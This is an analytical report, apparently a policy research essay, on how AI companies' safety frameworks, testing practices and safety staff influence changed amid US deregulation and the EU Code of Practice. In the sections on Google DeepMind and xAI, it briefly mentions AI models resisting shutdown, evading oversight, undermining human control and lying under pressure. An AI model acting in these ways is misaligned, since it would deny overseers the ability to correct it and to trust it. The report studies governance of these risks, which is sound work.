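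In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". But it also asked the Commerce Department to create voluntary tests for major AI risks and to develop guidelines for "responsible scaling", a term close to the name of Anthropic's safety policy. Google wanted other countries to accept the results of tests in a developer's home country, so that a model would need testing only once. It opposed holding developers liable when customers misuse their models, and any disclosure rule that would reveal trade secrets.

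Meta (2024) told a Commerce Department agency that government tests would inform "whether we decide to release certain models". A year later, it spent most of its submission defending open models, which anyone can download, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta argued that export controls on these models would let China win the AI race. It also warned that differing state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

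Anthropic (2025) asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it more to do. It wanted federal staff who understood both AI and national security, and secure computers for testing models. It also wrote that developers "like Anthropic should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed those risks existed. This was more conditional than Dario Amodei's request to the Senate in July 2023, but Anthropic was still telling a hostile administration that it might need to regulate the company.

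### Dropping the word or dropping the work

Platformer counted one use of the word "safety" in OpenAI's submission, one in Google's and none in Meta's. OpenAI's submission actually used the word at least three times, each time to refer to an official body or to international standards and policies. Anthropic used it mainly in the names of government institutes.

Word counts are weak evidence of what a company's researchers were doing, though. Anthropic disclosed in its submission that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. Its staff had discovered this in their own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Anthropic also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of its testers' questions about making biological weapons. Anthropic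 was presenting its safety team's findings as national security concerns, an approach Platformer compared to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all four companies belong to, similarly described its job in *FMF Response* (2025) as developing best practices for managing the most significant national security risks. The work evidently continued, even if the companies used a different name for it.

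The new vocabulary could still affect which researchers had influence. Lehane's examples of dangers from frontier models were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He didn't discuss the possibility of a model escaping its developer's control, which many alignment researchers study. Anthropic came closest to discussing it, with a single request for a study of how to keep control of highly autonomous models. A policy team preparing to meet this administration would have had many more questions for a biosecurity tester than for an alignment researcher.

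All of this is better evidence of how the companies lobbied than of what they believed. They were answering a government that had said what it wanted to hear, as Altman was in 2023. When the White House published its Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed the plan's provisions on safety testing but, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, still called for transparency standards for AI development. In a submission that October, OpenAI (2025) praised the plan for recognising the importance of chips, data, talent and energy.

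### The commitments that vanished from Anthropic's website

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden White House in July 2023 from its Transparency Hub, a web page that tracked its promises. These commitments included sharing information about AI risks with other companies and researching bias and discrimination. The removal looked like an attempt to please the Trump administration.

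Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still followed the commitments. "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion", he wrote, and said the company was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported his explanation on 6 March, the day Anthropic sent its submission to the White House.

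Anthropic had restored the White House commitments to its hub by 28 August 2025, listing them fourth among eight sets of voluntary promises (Anthropic, 2025). The company may have restored them only because somebody noticed, and a watchdog can't easily check whether it kept following them in the meantime. But a company that wanted to distance itself from Biden's policies would have had little reason to put them back while Trump was in office, so the episode is weak evidence of a retreat.

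Trump's revocation of the order also had no legal effect on these promises, which the companies had made three months before Biden signed it.

### OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework

OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The most controversial addition allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a model that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

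There is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival's model has none. Suppose 100 people want to use AI to make a weapon, and 80 of them would use the rival's model anyway. OpenAI's safeguards can then stop at most 20 of them, while still inconveniencing all of its legitimate customers. But each company that relaxes its rules strengthens the same argument for the next one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls this a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages further loosening.

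When a tester at OpenAI says that a model has crossed a threshold, the clause now lets a product manager reply that a competitor's model crossed it last month. However, somebody has to investigate whether the competitor's safeguards are worse, and that job would naturally fall to safety staff. The clause is also awkward to use because OpenAI must announce any change. It does not appear to have announced one by March 2026.

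OpenAI's clause about competitors is poor evidence that the revocation weakened safety staff. Biden's order did not specify which safeguards companies had to use, so OpenAI could have written the same clause in 2023. Anthropic added a similar one to its own policy in October 2024, while Biden's order was in force and before the presidential election. Both companies were worried about competitors regardless of who was in government.

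OpenAI weakened other promises at the same time. It removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that it had also dropped a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Testing only the ordinary model can underestimate what a determined misuser could get from it, because it may refuse or answer badly where a specially trained version would do well. The order had not required tests of specially trained versions either. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

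### From months of testing to days

Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One person who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

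OpenAI disputed the report. A spokesperson said its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was not very fair to describe the testing as reduced. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, pointed to automation. A short test could also be enough for a model similar to one the testers already know. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, while the GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that took people weeks to find.

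OpenAI could have complied with Biden's order by testing a model for one afternoon and reporting the results. The reporting duty may still have had an indirect effect, since executives might avoid sending officials test results that look careless. But most of OpenAI's releases were probably too small for the duty to apply.

The timing is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. OpenAI's testers had one week for GPT-4o in May 2024, when the order was in force and California was considering SB 1047. Testing had therefore shrunk from months to days at least eight months before the revocation. Trump's return may have made it easier for executives to keep the schedule short, but it can't have been why they first shortened it.

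### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its usual safety report, saying that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. The rule is defensible if OpenAI applies it consistently, because reporting on every minor update would take time that testers could spend on more dangerous models. But two months earlier, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card, which described it as a frontier model.

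Biden's order had required reports to the government, not to the public. Companies had promised public reports in the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, which were voluntary and were not revoked. OpenAI had also been late before, publishing the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after launching the model. The lack of any card for GPT-4.1 was more unusual for a significant model than a late card, so it is some evidence that standards slipped in 2025.

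OpenAI continued to publish safety information about its models after the order was revoked. It published a system card for o3 on the day of its release, two days after GPT-4.1 came out. In May 2025 it opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, and in August it published a system card with GPT-5. By January 2026, California law required a public report at the release of the largest new models, so in this respect OpenAI had more legal obligations than when the federal retreat began.

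### Departures and another closed team

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since the company reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had left the post three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. After 11 years without writing code, he wanted to build things again. OpenAI had not announced the change. A spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity.

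OpenAI had meanwhile spread the preparedness work over several teams and put all decisions about safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal. A spokesperson said she was responsible for judging which safeguards a model needed. The reorganisation may have given one experienced person more authority, while the team that ran the tests lost its leader for the second time in nine months.

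Candela left abruptly, but he gave a plausible explanation and didn't mention a dispute. A former senior employee was more worried about Mądry's reassignment, saying that for a time nobody else in a safety role at OpenAI had real power. If that is accurate, the most damaging change came while Biden was still president.

Turnover on the board's Safety and Security Committee followed the same pattern. Five senior employees joined the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. By April 2025, only the head of security, Matt Knight, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs at the company. Of the other three, Mądry changed jobs in July 2024, John Schulman left in August, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in November. All three moves came before the revocation, and only Weng's came after Trump's election.

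OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Sam Altman had announced the team in September 2024 and put Joshua Achiam in charge of promoting the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Platformer reported that the team's seven members moved to other teams and that Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

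OpenAI created the team while binding rules still seemed possible and closed it during the federal retreat, which fits the hypothesis well. But the team's job was to promote the mission, which is very different from testing models for dangerous abilities, and neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 would have given a company much reason to keep it. Its closure suggests that executives saw less need for a separate group to promote the mission, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a biosecurity tester could delay a launch.

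The same month, several researchers who worked on safeguards publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that they were warning of the technology's risks. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, objected to its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her complaint had little to do with federal AI safety policy.

### What OpenAI's safety staff still achieved

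The best evidence against a general retreat is OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent, a model launched in July 2025 that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having reached the framework's "High" threshold for helping people make biological weapons. The company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold. It turned on the safeguards the framework requires at that level, including monitoring of conversations about biology, and did the same for GPT-5 the following month.

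Six months after the revocation, OpenAI applied the stricter standard when the evidence was ambiguous, although no federal rule required it to. The decision made its products slightly more expensive to run and sometimes more annoying to use, since the safeguards also block some legitimate questions. A company that had stopped listening to its safety staff could have used the lack of definitive evidence as an excuse to wait. European rules on general-purpose models were about to take effect, so pressure from regulators there may have played a part.

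OpenAI was also willing to pay for senior safety staff. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus equity, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The post had lost two leaders in less than a year. The salary shows that executives wanted somebody good, but not how often they intended to take that person's advice.

### Expectations and DeepSeek

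The revocation could still have mattered by changing what companies expected. OpenAI's executives might have kept testing models at length and publishing system cards promptly in 2023 because they thought Congress would soon require both, then relaxed once that threat had passed. If so, the important date is Trump's election victory in November 2024, which made the revocation predictable, rather than 20 January 2025.

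Counting from the November 2024 election instead of the revocation explains only a little more, since testing times, late system cards and the loss of safety leaders had all become problems by that summer. What the companies told the government clearly changed after the election, but that is also the easiest thing for a company to change. The missing system card and the weaker promises in the new framework also came after the election, and lower expectations of regulation could have contributed to both.

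The effect of revoking the order is hard to isolate because DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. The model performed about as well as several American ones, and Lehane cited it in March as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". This competition would have given executives a strong reason to shorten tests and hurry releases even if Biden's order had stayed in force. OpenAI therefore faced less threat of regulation and more competition at the same time, and both would have pushed its decisions in the same direction.

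## Why did companies under the same US rules diverge?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about the same danger in 2025. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. In September Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own, along with the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Both companies had watched the Trump administration turn against safety rules and faced new competition from DeepSeek. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were under the same pressures, yet their safety staff seem to have had very different amounts of influence. Shared pressure can't explain these differences by itself.

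### Who decides at Anthropic

An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, a power the company planned to give it gradually, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees therefore have a lot of say over who runs the company, but they don't approve ordinary launches. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

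Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

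On paper, this gives a safety official more power than anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because the officer's job includes approving launches. The officer also reviews major contracts and checks whether safety work gets enough resources. But the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. And in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who has a strong interest in the next model's success.

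Ordinary staff have some protection too. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted risk reports, so a tester can check what the executives claimed about the tests. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Anthropic's safeguards before the rewrite

A year after publishing its first safety framework, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. This loosening came in October 2024, before the federal retreat.

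In May 2025, well into the retreat, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. They include software that blocks dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights. The company wasn't certain that its new model had reached the threshold that required them, but it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later.

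However, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet earlier that month. On 14 May it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The decision to activate ASL-3 is still good evidence that safety staff could impose burdens on the company without a federal rule, but they were enforcing a slightly weaker standard than the one in force at the start of the month.

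### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a very different one. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared the two versions. The changes that matter most for safety staff are these:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would stop training or release if it could not keep risks acceptable | Promises a delay only for a highly capable model when Anthropic is clearly ahead; otherwise a pause is optional |
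| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | No such case promised; the threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
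| Public reporting | System cards and reports on particular safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, some safeguards planned for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

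This is the most direct public evidence that the federal retreat changed a company's safety policy. In the main hypothesis, the retreat affects companies by making them less afraid of punishment, but Anthropic gave a different reason. It argued that if it paused while competitors kept going, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

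A rule that binds competitors can help a safety team by making delays cheaper. Suppose two weeks of extra testing are worth $5 million to a company even if it expects no penalty for an accident. If the delay would cost $6 million in sales lost to a competitor, the company won't do the testing. If every competitor must do the same tests, the delay might cost only $2 million, and the company should agree to it even without the threat of a fine.

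There are two reasons to doubt that politics was decisive. A company under commercial pressure would find it convenient to blame Washington, and the old policy was less strict than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was.

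Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still think a company whose main problem is its competitors' behaviour should push harder for regulation. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or level of investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would have been better evidence of safety staff's standing than the list of goals is.

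The new policy gives testers less leverage, but it may also reduce the pressure on them to interpret ambiguous results favourably. Under the old policy, a tester who found that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason to avoid that finding. The finding now goes into a risk report, and executives must explain why they are going ahead anyway.

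The change to the threshold for automated research deserves more suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. To its credit, it had already published a report on sabotage risk from its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, without waiting for the model to cross the old threshold.

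Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the day before that statement. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He didn't identify a decision he opposed, and he was thinking of studying poetry. His letter suggests that staff felt pressure to compromise, but it is weak evidence about the rewrite.

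Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The most important change for governance came on 29 April, when the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This was three weeks after the company announced its Mythos model, so alarm about the model may have prompted the change as easily as pressure from officials.

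### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust. Its framework has nevertheless grown steadily, with major revisions in February and September 2025, both during the federal retreat.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, added thresholds for significant but not yet severe dangers. A model reaches one of these thresholds when it can understand its situation and evade oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google will then periodically assess the risk from using the model inside the company as well as from releasing it. Alignment researchers would presumably do much of that work.

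It is much less clear whether they could stop a release. The framework's governance section is one paragraph and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, praises the new thresholds but criticizes the section for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The reason may be legal. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with California's SB 53, but Google apparently didn't, so the state might be able to enforce any promise in Google's framework about who decides.

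Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models, and it can count a release as adding little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar provisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that such provisions could let the whole industry weaken its standards together.

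Google's best-known lapse was the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had released the model without the safety report it had promised to publish. Google published a six-page model card in April, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google published a longer report in late June.

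That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the first public version a "preview", and the lawmakers wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it.

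If Google's account is right, the safety tests took place and only the publication was late. Testers can do their work on time without controlling what the company tells the public. The episode is therefore better evidence of declining transparency than of testers losing influence over launches.

The changes in 2026 are more worrying for safety staff's independence. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that about 90 people who worked on responsible AI would move in early September from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists. Some people at Google worried that the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. The move came when pressure for regulation was high, and it fits the idea that such pressure strengthens policy staff at researchers' expense.

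Google was also changing its leaders, so the move may have had more to do with new management than with regulation. *Google DeepMind CEO and four other AI leaders step down* (Mark, 2026) relayed a Barron's report of a shake-up at Alphabet's AI division. In September two researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned over safety. Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). His warning was as much about the whole field as about Google.

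### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so no director or shareholder can force him to listen to safety staff. In November 2023, less than three weeks after Biden signed his executive order, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. The company said they would continue to support responsible development. The team had worked largely on problems such as bias rather than on catastrophic risks, but the timing still fits the hypothesis poorly, because one might expect a company preparing for strict regulation to keep such a team, if only for appearances.

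Meta published its first framework for frontier models in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, as it had promised in Seoul. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises not to release a model it judges high-risk, and to stop developing one that poses a critical risk. But a risk is critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that a risk isn't critical if a competitor's model had the same ability. Senior managers make the final judgement.

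When Meta plans to let anyone download a model, stopping a launch matters more there than at its competitors. OpenAI can add a filter to ChatGPT a week after release, but Meta can't recall a model from thousands of private computers. Tests before release should therefore be particularly valuable at Meta. Yet Nolan points out that the model card for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was about as short and vague as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

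In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Employees had done these reviews, and a product team often couldn't launch a feature until the reviewers approved it. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new or complicated problems. In October it cut jobs in the organisation that did the reviews. Most of this work concerned apps such as Instagram rather than dangerous abilities in AI models, although NPR found that Meta was also considering automating AI safety reviews.

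### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a legal form that requires directors to consider the public good. The company gave up that status by May 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. xAI has never published a credible account of who could stop a model release that Musk wanted.

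Like Google and Meta, xAI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but missed that deadline and published it in August. One of its standards was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not in xAI's.

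The delay coincided with several public failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler, and the next day xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's approach irresponsible, and Samuel Marks, of Anthropic, called it reckless. Both worked for competitors. Marks conceded that Anthropic and other companies had problems too, but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

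In January 2026 several governments began investigating xAI because Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children. CNN reported that three members of the company's small safety team, including the head of product safety, had left in the weeks before the scandal. Many others were leaving too, and half of the twelve founders had gone by February. As at OpenAI, high turnover makes the safety departures harder to interpret, but losing three people would weaken a very small team whatever their reasons for leaving.

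### The companies side by side

| Company | Final say on a release | Momentum, 2023–24 | Retreat, January 2025 to March 2026 | Renewed pressure, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | First framework; Leike and Schulman arrive from OpenAI | Activates ASL-3 safeguards; drops pause commitment; Sharma leaves | Trust gains power over outside reviews; Jacob Coxon resigns |
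| Google DeepMind | Unnamed internal bodies | First framework | Widens framework twice; late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adds earlier thresholds; responsibility team moves to global affairs; two researchers resign |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision | First framework; closes two safety teams | Loosens framework; shortens tests; no system card for GPT-4.1; adds safeguards to ChatGPT agent | Puts safety teams under a research leader; slows work on one model |
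| Meta | Senior managers | Breaks up Responsible AI team | First framework; thin card for Llama 4; plans to automate many risk reviews | Signs the September accord |
| xAI | Unclear; Musk controls the company | Gives up benefit-corporation status | Framework six months late; no safety report at Grok 4's launch; safety staff leave | Agrees to voluntary government testing; signs the September accord |

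### Beliefs, control and customers

Founders' beliefs probably explain why Anthropic started early. Several of its founders left OpenAI because of disagreements about safety, and they hired people with similar concerns. But a founder's public warnings are a poor guide to how a company behaves. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Yet his company, xAI, received the lowest grade of the five American companies in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

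Ownership explains less of the divergence than it first seems to. One man controls each of the two American companies with the worst grades in that edition, Meta and xAI. But control is also concentrated at Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes, and Anthropic's founders are about to hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Concentrated control makes safety staff dependent on what a few people want, which could help or hurt them. Independent oversight isn't reliable either, since OpenAI's board fired Altman but couldn't prevent his return.

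The companies' business models fit the differences better. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which may refuse to buy a model that leaks their data or behaves unpredictably. Its safety researchers can therefore argue that their work helps sales, much as managers in the 1980s presented their safety offices as good business. Meta, by contrast, earns its money from advertising. xAI has marketed Grok as less restrained than its competitors, so a safety researcher there who asks for more restraint is arguing against a selling point. But business customers care much more about reliability than about whether a model could one day escape human control, so business models explain support for reliability work better than support for work on keeping models under control. Google also sells to businesses, yet it published its Gemini model card late.

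Government contracts explain very little of the divergence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. xAI got its contract within a week of Grok praising Hitler, so the contracts evidently did not depend on a good safety record. They also did not make the companies behave alike, since Anthropic later fought the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. A company can also become more willing to work with the military and more careful about catastrophic risks at the same time. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons on the same day that it published a longer safety framework.

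A company's commercial position should also matter, because a company that is behind has more to gain from releasing a model quickly. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta was struggling to keep up when it released Llama 4, and xAI had started years after the others. OpenAI is the main exception, because it gave its testers only a week for GPT-4o in 2024, when it was the market leader. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment when its business was growing very fast, although it said it was worried about falling behind.

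With only five companies to compare, almost any difference between Anthropic and xAI will look like an explanation. Business model and commercial position seem the most plausible explanations to me on this evidence, though founders' beliefs seem to have mattered most at the start.

### What a shared climate can explain

A shared political climate could still explain a trend common to all the companies. Between March and July 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model with a missing, late or very thin safety report. Anthropic, the fifth company, published a long system card with its new models in May. Four such lapses in five months suggest a common cause. It could have been the federal retreat, but it could also have been competition, which had intensified after DeepSeek released R1 in January.

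The same climate can also affect companies by different amounts if they expect different consequences. Suppose two companies each have a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident and would face a $1 billion penalty under a proposed rule. The first expects a 50% chance of punishment after an accident, and the second, which has better lawyers, expects 10%. If the chance of the rule passing falls from 50% to 10%, the first company's expected yearly penalty falls by $4 million and the second's by only $0.8 million, so the first has a much stronger reason to cut its safety budget.

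Different exposure to the same rule can explain why one company retreats further than another, but not why companies moved in opposite directions. Google widened its framework and Anthropic added safeguards in the same year that OpenAI loosened its policy. Many of the differences also began before federal pressure eased. Anthropic published its framework two months before Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, and federal pressure was rising at both times.

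The companies also influence one another, so they aren't five independent tests of the hypothesis. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reports. If that happened, one company's reaction to the political climate would look like a reaction by the whole industry.

Comparing parts of one company that work under different rules would be more informative. Meta's plan to automate risk reviews offers a small example. According to NPR, Meta announced internally that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. Meta had the same owner, business model and competitors in the US and Europe, but European law was stricter, and reviewers there apparently kept more of their role.

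## What does signing the EU Code of Practice show?

European law binds all five American companies when they offer their models in Europe, and four of them have signed at least part of a voluntary code for complying with it. One clause of the code covers who manages a model's dangers and what resources and independence they have. No American law in force comes as close to describing the standing of safety staff within a company. But signing the code is weak evidence that a company has given its safety staff such standing. xAI signed the chapter containing this clause, and a year later reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

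### The Act and the code

Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model among these risks. The extra duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

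The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If it had a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident and a 50% chance of punishment after one, the maximum fine would add €6 million to its expected yearly cost, whereas a single fine under California's SB 53 would add $10,000. Real fines would probably be well below the maximum, but the EU penalty is still a much bigger threat than any American law so far.

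Independent experts drafted the code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to models with systemic risk. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that follow the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Zacherl's unofficial copy, *Code of Practice* (2025).

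### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

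Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act at least on safety staff, because the Act's article on systemic risk doesn't say which executive should monitor that risk and the code covers this in some detail. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the Act.

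### The clause on responsibility

Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter has three parts: responsibilities, resources and risk culture. For the first, a company must divide four jobs clearly among its board, executives and working teams. The code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

- **Oversight:** A board committee or another independent body watches over the company's management of systemic risk.
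- **Ownership:** The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks on them and is responsible for risk assessments. This person must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- **Assurance:** Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or another independent body whether the whole system is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

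The arrangement combines responsibility inside research and product teams with an independent check.

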